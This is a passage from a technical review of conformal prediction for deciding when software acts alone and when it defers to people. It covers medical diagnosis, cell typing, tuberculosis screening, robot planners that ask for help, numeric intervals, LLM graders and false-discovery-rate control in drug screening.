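Detecting a change doesn't make the prediction sets valid. With the new scanner, the miss rate was above α at every level, so any diagnoses accepted before the alarm would carry that higher risk. The main article doesn't report how many biopsies from the three outside sources the system would have accepted at α = 0.001, or how many of those diagnoses would have been wrong.

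Restoring the guarantee takes much more data than detecting that it has failed. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to find tumours in lymph-node images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others. Coverage fell below its target at the new clinics and recovered after recalibration on 1,000 of their images. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested smaller calibration sets. They classified colon tissue with a target of 90% coverage and repeated the calibration many times. With 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, a shortfall that disappeared with 200 cases. Ten biopsies may therefore be enough to detect that a laboratory is different, but they are far too few to recalibrate for it, especially at α = 0.001.

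The mix of diagnoses can change too. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage failed when they changed only the proportions of tumour and normal images. Calibrating by class, as in the prostate system, protects coverage against this change as long as new cancers look like the earlier ones. The error rate among accepted diagnoses still depends on the mix, because a benign label is more likely to be wrong where more patients have cancer.

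### Cell types from gene activity

Later papers propose using set size in other clinical and laboratory tasks. In *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*, López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues (2025) identify the type of individual cells from the activity of their genes. They suggest that software could label a cell automatically when its prediction set contains only one type, and that an expert could choose among the candidates when it contains several.

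Their system first tries to remove cells of types that were absent from the training data. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the gene activity of known cells, and a cell that it reconstructs badly may be of a new type. The system flags a cell if its reconstruction error is unusually large compared with those of the calibration cells, and it gives prediction sets only to the remaining cells.

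This filter produces many false alarms when new types are rare. In one experiment, the new type made up 1.5% of cells from healthy lungs. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of known cells, a batch of 1,000 would contain about 49 false alarms and at most 15 correct ones. A filter that flags fewer cells lets more new ones through, and their prediction sets can't contain the right type. In the pancreas experiments, coverage fell well short of its target when the filter flagged few cells and recovered as the team let it flag more.

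The filter can also detect a wider change in the data without labels. If cells are exchangeable, the ranks of their reconstruction errors should be spread evenly. The ranks were close to even for healthy lungs but clearly uneven for lung-cancer patients, whose immune cells differ from those of the healthy donors in the training data. Coverage was also further from its target for these patients.

López-De-Castro and colleagues report coverage and average set size in the main article, but not accuracy among the single-label sets they propose to accept. With many cell types, this accuracy can't be calculated from coverage alone.

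### Tuberculosis from coughs

Kafentzis and Selisios (2026), in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, did measure accuracy among accepted cases. Their data contain 9,772 coughs from 1,105 people in seven countries, 295 of whom had tuberculosis. Coughs from the same person are not independent, because they share a throat, a microphone and a room. Treating them as separate calibration cases would break exchangeability and make coverage look more certain than it is. Kafentzis and Selisios therefore averaged the model's probabilities for each person and built one prediction set per patient. Screening decisions are also made per patient. They kept all of a person's coughs together when splitting the data into training, calibration and test sets.

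They treated singletons as accepted and two-label sets as cases for further testing. The table shows the results for CatBoost, a set of decision trees and one of their two models, using coughs alone and coughs plus clinical details such as age, fever and weight loss. The last column shows the result of applying the singleton formula to the reported coverage.

| Inputs | α | Singletons | Reported accuracy among singletons | Accuracy of the sets' own labels |
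|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coughs | 0.10 | 57% | 74% | 82% |
| Coughs | 0.05 | 40% | 84% | 88% |
| Coughs and clinical details | 0.10 | 69% | 80% | 87% |
| Coughs and clinical details | 0.05 | 48% | 90% | 92% |

The two accuracy columns differ because Kafentzis and Selisios scored a separate yes-or-no prediction instead of the label in the set. That prediction is "tuberculosis" whenever the probability exceeds about 0.3, a threshold they chose to balance missed cases against false alarms. If a label needed a probability of at least 0.4 to enter the set, a patient with a 0.35 probability of tuberculosis would get a set containing only "no tuberculosis" but a yes-or-no prediction of "tuberculosis". A clinic would have to decide which of the two to act on before it could know its error rate.

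Either way, well over 10% of accepted predictions were wrong despite the 90% coverage target. The reported 74% for coughs alone is only slightly better than the 73% a system would get by clearing everyone, since 73% of the participants didn't have tuberculosis. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the errors among the accepted predictions were missed infections, which matter most in screening.

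### Cervical cells and disagreement among experts

All these error rates assume that the reference label is correct, although experts often disagree. For the prostate study, 23 specialists had independently graded 87 biopsies. At α = 0.33, the system's prediction sets included 65% of the specialists' individual grades, close to the 67% target.

Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, made a stricter comparison using smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts each labelled 438 small images as normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact. The team compared each image's prediction sets with all the labels the experts gave it. Across three models and three ways of building the sets, only about a third of the sets matched exactly. Some left out a label an expert had chosen, and others included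 labels no expert had chosen. A reviewer therefore can't assume that every label in a set is plausible.

Hagos and colleagues report coverage for the set size that did worst, which was between 83% and 93% at α = 0.05, but they don't report accuracy among singletons. If singletons were a separate group in that analysis, they matched the experts' majority label at least that often. This estimate is probably favourable, because the team had removed images on which no two experts agreed.

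They also tested whether prediction sets grow when the images are unfamiliar. Adding visual noise made sets grow for only one of the three models, and substituting images of bone marrow made them grow for only one other model. The high share of flagged biopsies in the atypical prostate group therefore may not hold elsewhere.

### Controlling accepted errors directly

Some of the 2026 proposals explicitly target the accepted cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) aims for equal coverage at every set size, which it uses to measure uncertainty. For singletons, coverage equals accuracy, so this would bring the error rate among accepted cases close to α. *Act or Defer* first selects patients for immediate action while limiting the expected share of wrong selections, then gives prediction sets for the patients it defers.

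*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) applies a similar idea to facts that software extracts from drug labels and radiology reports. The method accepts every item above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. The threshold is the lowest at which the error rate among accepted calibration items is at most α. The paper presents this as a guarantee for new items, but a threshold that only just meets the limit on one sample doesn't allow for chance variation. If 5 of 100 accepted calibration items are wrong, the true error rate could easily be 8%.

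## Robots that ask for help when several actions remain plausible

For the biopsies, the important error rate was the one among diagnoses no pathologist would check. Robotics researchers usually judge a robot and its human helper together, by whether they complete the task. Marginal coverage is enough to guarantee a chosen rate of task completion, provided the helper never makes a mistake.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach in *Robots That Ask For Help*, with a system called KnowNo. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model that plans the robot's actions may confidently pick the metal one. With KnowNo, the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

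### From an instruction to a prediction set

KnowNo turns each decision into a multiple-choice question:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four different actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers which option is correct, and the software records the probability of each letter.
3. Every option whose probability reaches the conformal cutoff enters the prediction set.
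4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person sees the set and picks the right option, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Each candidate action gets a letter because a language model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, so a long description of the right action could score below a short description of a wrong one.

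The nonconformity score is one minus the probability of the correct option, as in the squirrel example. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and set δ, the permitted chance of a bad calibration set, to 0.01. With these numbers, guaranteeing 85% success requires calibrating at about α = 0.11.

### Why marginal coverage is enough for the whole system

The robot performs the right action if it is the only one in the set, and the helper picks it if the set also contains others. The task fails only if the right action is not in the set, which happens with probability at most α. Marginal coverage of 85% therefore gives a task success rate of at least 85%, without requiring selection-conditional coverage.

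Ren and colleagues tested this on real robots. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot picked up objects and put them in drawers or bins, with a target of 85%. In a second experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences about which the language model had only partial information, with a target of 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of the model's raw probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Ren and colleagues tuned that threshold so that both methods planned equally well.

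| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The guarantee assumes that the robot carries out its plans perfectly. The kitchen robot chose the right plan often enough to meet the guarantee, but it completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan.

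With a worse language model, the robot asks for help more often but doesn't fail more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E over A and B. In a test of planning alone, 87% of its kitchen plans were still correct, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the better model.

The guarantee does not limit the error rate of the unassisted actions. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. Ren and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong plans came from trials in which the robot acted alone, so the error rate in those trials could be anywhere from zero to 39% (13/33). The food-sorting robot finished 8% of its trials without help, so it could have met its 75% target even if all of those had failed.

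The failures also differ in how much harm they do, although they all count equally towards α. If the set has several options and all are wrong, the helper stops the robot and the food isn't heated, but if it contains only the metal bowl, the robot puts the bowl in the microwave.

In another experiment, the robot had two arms that could each reach only part of a table, and every instruction was ambiguous. It asked for help in 92% of cases and acted on a guess in the rest. Its plans were right 84% of the time, against a target of 85%.

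### When the helper makes mistakes

Ren and colleagues assumed faithful help in their experiments and list this as a limitation. Suppose instead that the helper errs with probability r when the set contains the right action. The system can now fail in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

P(system error) ≤ α + r × (share escalated)

With α = 0.05, r = 0.10 and 40% of cases escalated, the limit is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 9%, nearly twice the 5% the user asked for. In the kitchen experiment, a helper with the same r could have raised the share of wrong plans from 13% to almost 20%.

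Lowering α doesn't necessarily lower the limit, because larger sets lead to more questions, and the helper answers some of them incorrectly. If α = 0.02 raised the escalated share from 40% to 75%, the limit would rise to 9.5%. With r = 0.10, a stricter α lowers the limit only if it prevents more than 10 misses for every 100 additional questions. A robot that always asks has the same error rate as the helper.

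For tasks with several steps, the average number of help requests per task replaces the share escalated. If the robot makes three requests and the helper answers each wrongly with probability r = 0.10, the helper's mistakes could add up to 30 percentage points to the task failure rate. A later section covers how accurately people choose from prediction sets.

A helper can also do harm when the prediction set doesn't contain the right action. The proof assumes that the person then stops the robot. If the person picks the least bad option instead, the failure rate stays the same, but the robot performs a wrong action.

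### Calibrating on whole tasks

High coverage at each step does not ensure high coverage over a long task. If each of ten steps has 95% coverage and misses are independent, all ten sets will contain the right action only about 60% of the time. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before.

KnowNo treats a whole task as one calibration case and gives it the score of its worst step. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 to the right actions in a three-step task, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The cutoff comes from these task scores, and the robot applies it at every step of a new task. All the sets contain the right action exactly when the worst step's score is no higher than the cutoff, so the usual rank argument applies to the whole task.

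The calibration tasks cover only situations that follow correct actions. A wrong action can take the robot into situations unlike these, but the task has already failed by then, so the success guarantee still holds.

The guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, where a task includes the surroundings, the instruction and what the person actually wants. Ren and colleagues drew both sets of tasks from the same distribution, so their experiments met this condition by design. The condition would not hold for a robot that moves to a new home, with different objects and people who phrase requests differently. The guarantee is also an average, so the robot may fail far more often on some types of request than on others.

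When several actions are acceptable, calibration uses the one with the highest model probability at each step. The guarantee then holds only if the helper also chooses the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, so someone who would be happy with either Coke or Sprite must choose whichever one the model ranks higher.

### Limiting how often the robot asks

KnowNo is designed to keep sets small on average but doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents RCIP, a system that limits both the miss rate and the share of tasks in which the robot asks for help. RCIP predicts what the person intends and finds the best action for each possible intention. If a carrot could count as "vegetables" or "produce" and both go in the same bin, the robot doesn't need to ask.

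RCIP has two settings: a probability threshold and a temperature, which makes the model's probabilities more or less even. Lidard and colleagues test a grid of 10,000 combinations on 400 calibration tasks to check whether the miss rate and the help rate are both below their limits. With 99% confidence, all combinations that pass the test meet both limits. If none passes, the method can't guarantee both. In a simulated hallway, tightening the two limits left fewer valid combinations, and eventually none.

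In tasks with several steps, the limit on requests for help has to account for wrong actions. After a wrong action, the robot is in unfamiliar situations and might ask constantly. This happens in at most a share α of tasks, so the guaranteed limit is the calibrated help rate plus α. To guarantee that the robot asks for help in at most 40% of tasks with α = 0.15, the user has to calibrate for a help rate of 25%.

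The table compares reported help rates at nearly equal rates of correct plans.

| Task | Target | Correct plans without help | KnowNo asks | RCIP asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles in narrow hallways (simulated) | 85% | 59% | 58% | 27% |
| Sorting household objects | 75% | 58% | 98% | 87% |
| Sorting with two arms | 75% | 40% | 93% | 85% |

RCIP halved the number of requests for help in simulation, but on real robots it still needed a person in more than four out of five tasks. In a fourth experiment, a robot accompanied a person around a simulated house. The reported help rate was 0%, and 86% of plans were correct, compared with 61% without help. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a robot that never asks for help should do no better than one without a helper.

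Other researchers reduce requests for help by changing the language model or its prompts. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain what is ambiguous before the conformal step. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the model with a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains both the right action and a wrong one, then calibrates the model as usual.

Optimising image classifiers to produce more single-label prediction sets was risky because it could add errors among the cases accepted without review. When a robot and its helper are judged together, asking for help less often doesn't change the limit of α on their combined error rate. If the helper sometimes makes mistakes, asking less often lowers the total error.

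### Consulting other robots first

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to teams of robots. The robots choose actions in turn, and each robot's language model receives the choices made so far. If a robot's prediction set holds more than one action, the robots start the step again in a different order. They ask a person for help only after a fixed number of attempts.

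The main experiment used GPT-3.5 and 110 household scenarios with up to 15 robots. With a target of 90%, the robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions, and 94.6% of plans were correct. With a target of 95%, they asked for help with 8.1% of decisions, and 96.6% of plans were correct. Even at the lower target, a mission in which ten robots each make five decisions would produce about two requests. With the weaker Llama 2-7B, the robots asked for help with 25% of decisions at the lower target and 40% at the higher one.

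Those runs went straight to a person, with no new order tried. In a separate test of five scenarios with three robots, changing the robots' order once produced single-action sets in two scenarios. In one of these, a robot was choosing between going to a water bottle or the fridge, although the bottle was inside the closed fridge. When another robot went first, its set contained only the fridge.

Wang and colleagues argue that reordering preserves the guarantee because the order of the robots also varies in the calibration data. This is true of an order chosen at random, but the team keeps an order because it gave singletons, which is again selection by set size. Suppose that each task has one step and two possible orders, and that in 10% of tasks one order gives a wrong singleton and the other gives a correct set of two. A random order misses the right action in 5% of all tasks, while a team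 that reorders until it gets a singleton misses it in 10%.

### Including failures of execution

Unlike the systems above, the one in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) doesn't assume that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. It samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each as a video and has a language model describe the outcomes. The prediction set can include any of these descriptions and "none of the above". If it contains one outcome, the robot acts, and if it contains several, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot probably can't do the task, so a person takes over the controls even though the set has just one member.

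Calibration used 80 tasks and a target success rate of 85%. When a robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, it reached that rate on clear instructions. People had to intervene in 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. The intervention rate was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several versions of its control policy disagreed. The guarantee now depends on the descriptions matching what the robot's movements would do.

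Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on the outcome of the task instead. Their models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. At each decision, the system estimates how far the robot's planned movement is from what an expert would do, and asks the expert to act if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It does not use a prediction set. They test thresholds by running complete tasks with the expert involved and counting the failures. They then choose the threshold that leads to the fewest requests for help among those that pass a statistical test for the permitted failure rate.

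The count includes every kind of failure, so the robot's movements and the helper can be imperfect. But the helper must be as reliable in use as it was during calibration. In these experiments, the expert was another trained control policy, not a person.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on four groups of simulated tasks and met the target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. Some targets were low. On the longest tasks, one model had a target of 40% and reached 42.7%, with the expert making two-thirds of the decisions. Across all four groups, the same model succeeded 62.8% of the time without help and 72.0% with it. When it asked equally often but at random moments, it succeeded 65.5% of the time, so most of the gain came from its timing.

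The system can also store the expert's corrections as examples for later tasks. This changes how the robot behaves, so each update requires a new calibration on fresh tasks. Recalibrating is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to repeat every calibration task from the same starting position for each candidate threshold.

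## Numeric predictions and drug candidates: acting on interval width or bounds

A robot can act when its prediction set contains a single action, but a numeric interval never shrinks to a single answer in the same way. A routing rule for numeric predictions therefore has to use either the interval's width or its bounds.

### Which intervals vary in width

Suppose software estimates children's skeletal age from hand X-rays, and a clinic accepts an estimate without review if its interval is at most 30 months wide. The software predicts 120 months for two children. One child's X-ray is clear, and the other's shows the hand at an awkward angle.

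The plain nonconformity score |y − ŷ|, the distance between the true value y and the prediction ŷ, gives every interval the same width, so a width limit would send both X-rays for review or neither.

The normalised score divides this distance by σ(x), an estimate of the typical error for a case with features x, so the interval is ŷ plus or minus the cutoff times σ(x).

Conformalized quantile regression starts with a predicted low value l(x) and high value u(x), and uses the larger of l(x) − y and y − u(x) as its score. It then moves each end of the interval by the cutoff.

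| Score | Model's output for the two X-rays | Cutoff | Clear X-ray | Awkward X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 120 for both | 18 | 102–138 (width 36) | 102–138 (width 36) |
| Normalised | Typical errors of 6 and 15 | 2 | 108–132 (width 24) | 90–150 (width 60) |
| Quantile | Ranges of 110–130 and 95–150 | 3 | 107–133 (width 26) | 92–153 (width 61) |

With either of the last two scores, the clinic accepts the clear X-ray and reviews the other.

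Calibration changes the widths but not their order. The quantile method adds the same 6 months to every width, and the normalised method multiplies every typical error by the same number. A clinic that accepts the narrowest 70% of intervals would therefore accept the same X-rays without calibration. Calibration matters if the limit is a fixed number of months, because it changes how many intervals pass.

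### Accepting narrow intervals

Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Conformalized Selective Regression*, use the quantile method and accept a prediction if its interval is narrower than a chosen limit. They set α = 0.05 and tested the rule on four data sets, which cover reoffending, crime rates, medical insurance and law students. They compared it with two other methods for withholding predictions. One estimates the variance of the outcome from the ten most similar cases, and the other is designed to treat demographic groups fairly.

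The table shows their results for random forests. Each figure is the mean squared error of the accepted predictions, divided by the largest such error among the compared models on that data set.

| Data | Width rule, 95% accepted | Width rule, 80% accepted | Better of the two alternatives, 80% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 0.785 | 0.589 | 0.656 |
| Reoffending | 0.943 | 0.852 | 0.914 |
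| Medical insurance | 0.593 | 0.501 | 0.592 |
| Law students | 0.970 | 0.913 | 0.959 |

The width rule had the lowest error in 37 of 48 comparisons across three kinds of model and four acceptance rates. It also did best on 20 of 25 further data sets. But with a neural network on the law-student data, lowering the acceptance rate from 95% to 80% reduced the error only from 0.914 to 0.912, so the widths did almost nothing to identify the bad predictions.

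These results measure average error, while the conformal guarantee is about how often the intervals contain the true value. Sokol and colleagues state that guarantee only for all cases together. For the accepted cases, it implies the same bound on the miss rate as for singletons, α divided by the automation rate. At α = 0.05 with 80% of cases accepted, at most 6.25% of the accepted intervals miss the true value on average.

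The miss rate among accepted cases can nearly reach the bound when the widths are uninformative. Suppose that all cases are equally hard, with normally distributed errors, but the model gives half of them intervals twice as wide as the others. Calibrating at α = 0.10 then produces intervals that miss about 1% of the time in the wide half and 19% in the narrow half. The average is still 10%, but a rule that accepts only the narrow half has a miss rate of 19%, just under the bound of 20%. Real widths usually carry some information, but any case whose difficulty the model underestimates gets an interval that is too narrow, and the width rule tends to accept such cases.

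Jin and Ren's recalibration can restore the guarantee for intervals chosen because they are short, and the next section describes how it performed on hospital stays.

### A bound on the error itself

Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye (2024), in *From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions*, also abstain when the interval is too long, and they relate its length to the size of the error. They assume each outcome is a true function's value plus noise. If an interval contains both the outcome and the true function's value, the distance between the two can't exceed the interval's length.

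The interval misses the outcome with probability at most α. It can miss the true function's value more often, because the conformal guarantee covers only outcomes. If the noise is equally likely to push the outcome up or down, the probability of missing the function's value is at most 2α. Adding the two gives

P(|outcome − true function| ≤ interval length) ≥ 1 − 3α

which is 70% at α = 0.10. This is an average over all cases. If the rule accepts half of them, the bound could fail for up to 60% of the accepted cases.

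The result also concerns the unknown true function instead of the model's prediction. A clinic would care more about the prediction, for which a simpler argument gives a stronger result. If the prediction always lies inside its interval, its error is at most the interval's length whenever the interval contains the outcome, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. Among accepted cases, the failure rate is again at most α divided by the automation rate.

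Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye tested their rule on simulated data in which the noise grew with distance from zero. Earlier work had shown that the ideal rule abstains when the noise's true standard deviation is above a limit, so they compared interval length with an ordinary estimate of that standard deviation. The estimate was often too low, while the interval length was usually above the true value, so abstaining based on length is more cautious. But much of this difference arises because the two quantities are on different scales. With normally distributed noise, even a perfect 90% interval is 3.3 standard deviations long, so the same numerical limit rejects more cases when applied to length.

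### When narrow intervals miss more often

Rubi and Katz (2026) argue in *Selective Prediction Intervals* that width is the wrong signal for deciding when to trust an interval. Their system, SelPI, trains one neural network to produce an interval, a single best estimate and a decision on whether to abstain. The network learns the intervals with a target of 95% coverage, without conformal calibration.

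The network has two outputs for abstaining, called gates. One is trained to detect intervals that are likely to miss the true value, and the other to detect best estimates that are likely to be far from it. The system accepts a case only if both gates accept it. This separates two kinds of failure that a width limit does not distinguish. An interval of 100–140 months with a best estimate of 105 contains a true age of 138, but the estimate is 33 months off. An interval of 118–122 months with an estimate of 120 is much narrower but misses a true age of 126, even though the estimate is only 6 months off.

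Across 18 data sets, width was a good guide to large errors within the interval but a bad guide to misses. Rubi and Katz measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a wider interval than a randomly chosen success. An uninformative signal scores 0.5. Width scored 0.72 for large errors and 0.38 for misses, so the intervals that missed tended to be narrower than those that didn't. The gate trained on misses scored 0.79.

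When the system accepted about 70% of cases, median coverage among them was 88.7% with a width limit and 94.6% with the gates. The gates accepted slightly wider intervals, but these missed the true value about half as often. The gates did not always reach the target coverage. On wine-quality data, coverage among accepted cases was 81% with the gates and 70% with the width limit.

This comparison favours the gates. Both rules chose among intervals from the same network, and training penalised that network mainly for misses on cases the gates tended to accept. Training did less to make the other intervals reliable, and a width limit accepts some of them. Conformal calibration would also have helped the width rule. With 95% marginal coverage and 70% of cases accepted, the average miss rate among accepted cases can't exceed 7.1%, but the width limit's median miss rate here was 11.3%.

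The gates helped least where the noise was similar for every case. They also didn't always give the best point estimates. On a large set of face photographs, SelectiveNet, an earlier system that learns to abstain but produces no intervals, estimated age more accurately by 1.3 to 1.5 years. Rubi and Katz say their accepted cases have no finite-sample coverage guarantee, and suggest calibrating on accepted cases to get one.

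### Interval width as a measure of doubt about ratings

Developers often use one language model to grade text written by another, for example by rating a summary from 1 to 5. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities the grading model gives to each possible rating to build a conformal interval for the rating that people would give. It uses the interval's width as a measure of uncertainty. The paper compares nine ways of building the intervals, with half of each data set used for calibration and half for testing.

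With GPT-4o mini as the grader and conformalized quantile regression, intervals for the factual consistency of summaries averaged 1.15 points wide and contained the human rating 94% of the time. The average width was 2.87 points for the coherence of summaries and 3.53 points for solutions to school mathematics problems, where the scale spans only 4 points. A rule that accepts intervals narrower than 2 points could automate many consistency ratings but probably few mathematics ones.

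Other methods gave much narrower intervals on the reasoning tasks but covered the human rating too rarely. One reduced the average width for mathematics to 2.15 points but covered only 85% of ratings, against a target of 90%. Another covered only 69% of ratings on a reading-comprehension task. These are averages over 30 random splits, so one unlucky calibration set doesn't explain them. Coverage that low is hard to reconcile with a correctly applied conformal method, which guarantees 90% on average over such splits.

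Ratings are also whole numbers, or averages of a few whole numbers, so a width limit can accept an interval that contains no possible rating. If only whole numbers are possible, an interval of 2.2–2.8 is narrow enough to be accepted but is certain to be wrong, just as an empty prediction set is.

Sheng and colleagues move the ends of each interval inward or outward to possible ratings. Shrinking 2.2–3.9 leaves a single rating, 3, and does not reduce coverage, because the parts removed contain no possible rating. Expanding it gives 2–4, which can only raise coverage. The choice affects which predictions people review. For example, 2.2–3.9 is wider than 2.9–4.1, but after shrinking it contains one rating and the other contains two. A user would therefore need to choose the adjustment before setting a width limit. Neither adjustment guarantees 90% coverage among the ratings that pass the limit.

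### Acting when the whole interval passes a threshold

Many decisions depend only on whether a value is high enough. Jin and Ren mention two examples. In a 2017 drug-screening study, Fredrik Svensson and others favoured compounds whose prediction sets contain only high values. Levitskaya proposed in 2023 that companies decide how much stock to hold based on whether a prediction set indicates strong or weak demand.

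Suppose a shop orders extra stock of a product only if the whole interval for next month's demand is above 500 units. An order is a mistake if demand turns out to be 500 or less, which means the interval missed the true value. Mistaken orders therefore make up at most a share α of all products.

As with the blood-pressure drug, a miss is harmless if the true value is above the interval. The shop can use a one-sided interval, which has a lower end but no upper end, so that none of α is allotted to these harmless misses. The lower end is then usually higher, so more products qualify, but every miss now means that demand was below the lower end.

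As with singletons, the error rate among the extra orders can be far above α, especially if few products qualify. The same problem is severe in drug screening, because researchers look for a few useful compounds among thousands.

### Why so many "active" compounds were inactive

In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) tested the rule on 41,127 compounds that laboratories had screened for activity against HIV. About 3% were active. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the compounds, calibrated on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. The prediction sets were one-sided, so each could contain "active" alone, both labels or neither, but none was empty.

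They then selected every compound whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected compounds were inactive at α = 0.10, and more than 35% were inactive at α = 0.01. Marginal coverage was almost exactly 1 − α at every level.

For example, suppose 300 compounds in a library of 10,000 are active, and every prediction set includes "active". Every miss is then an inactive compound whose set contains only "active", and at α = 0.10 the method produces about 1,000 of these. Even if the model also finds all 300 active compounds, 1,000 of the 1,300 selected are inactive, or 77%.

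At α = 0.01, about 100 selections are still false. If the selection includes half of the active compounds, it contains 150 active and about 100 inactive ones, so about 40% are false. Calibrating separately for each label, as in the prostate study, would barely change this, because 1% of the 9,700 inactive compounds is still 97.

A researcher could keep lowering α until few enough of the selections are false. If the model can clearly separate only 24 active compounds from the rest, a 10% error rate among the selected compounds allows fewer than three false selections in 10,000, so α must be below 0.0003. But the right α depends on the number of active compounds the model can separate, which varies with the model and the library.

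### Conformalized selection

Jin and Candès instead let the user choose the permitted error rate among selected compounds, and their method finds the cutoff. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected cases that are false. This share counts as zero when the method selects nothing.

Let c be the threshold, so that a compound is worth selecting if its true value is above c. The score V(x, y) must never decrease as y increases. The simplest choice is y minus the prediction. The method works as follows:

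1. Compute the score of each of the n calibration compounds with its true value, V(xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. Compute the score of each new compound as if its true value were exactly c.
3. Count how many calibration scores are lower than the new compound's score, and convert the count to a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores below V(x, c)) / (n + 1)

This version assumes that no scores tie. A small p-value is evidence that the compound's true value is above c. The p-value is the smallest α at which a one-sided prediction interval would lie entirely above c, so selecting every compound with p ≤ α selects the same compounds as the bound rule.

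When compounds are classed only as active or inactive, Jin and Candès recommend a score that puts every active compound above every inactive one. The count then includes only the inactive calibration compounds that the model rates as more likely to be active than the new compound. With 99 calibration compounds, three such cases give a p-value of (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04.

The next step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 for testing many hypotheses at once. It sorts the p-values of the m new compounds from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, where q is the permitted FDR. It then selects the k compounds with the smallest p-values.

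For five compounds and q = 0.10, the limits rise in steps of 0.02:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit (0.10 × k/5) | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | No |

The largest k whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so the procedure selects the first three compounds. The p-values before the third don't have to be within their own limits. If the first three were 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the first would be above its limit of 0.02, but the procedure would still select all three compounds because the third p-value is below its limit of 0.06.

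The limits come from an estimate of how many selections are false. If the cutoff is t, at most about mt of the m compounds will be both selected and false. With five compounds and a cutoff of 0.06, that is 0.3 compounds. Dividing by the three selected gives an estimated error rate of 10%. Johansson and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate the error rate among accepted cases as α divided by the automation rate. Conformalized selection selects as many compounds as it can while keeping this estimate at or below q, and Jin and Candès proved that the FDR is then at most q.

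If a compound's true value is c or lower, its score at c is at least as high as its score at the true value, so its p-value is at least as large as the one computed from the true value. The p-value computed from the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that a compound has both a true value of c or lower and a p-value of t or lower is therefore at most t. The harder part of the proof is showing that the procedure still works when all the p-values depend on the same calibration compounds.

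This differs from a standard p-value, which limits the chance of a small value among false cases alone. Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9% of the false cases have a p-value of 0.05 or lower. The FDR guarantee still holds because it requires only the limit on cases that are both false and selected.

### How many compounds the method finds

The table shows the results on the HIV data, averaged over 100 random splits. Each test set had about 8,200 compounds.

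| Permitted FDR | Compounds selected | Actual FDR | Active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 64 | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 240 | 50% | 41% |

The error rates match their targets closely, but at the strictest target the method misses 92% of the active compounds. This reflects the limited ability of a small, briefly trained network to separate the compounds, and Jin and Candès note that a better model might find more. The stricter Bonferroni correction selects only p-values of at most q/m. It limits the chance of even one false selection, and in their simulations it found almost nothing.

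In drug screening, the selected compounds go on to laboratory tests, which reveal the inactive ones at some cost. Nobody examines the rejected compounds again, and the guarantee does not limit how many of them are active. For medical triage, Jin and Candès therefore suggest that software instead select patients who appear to be at low risk and leave the rest to doctors. The FDR would then be the expected share of high-risk patients among those the software cleared.

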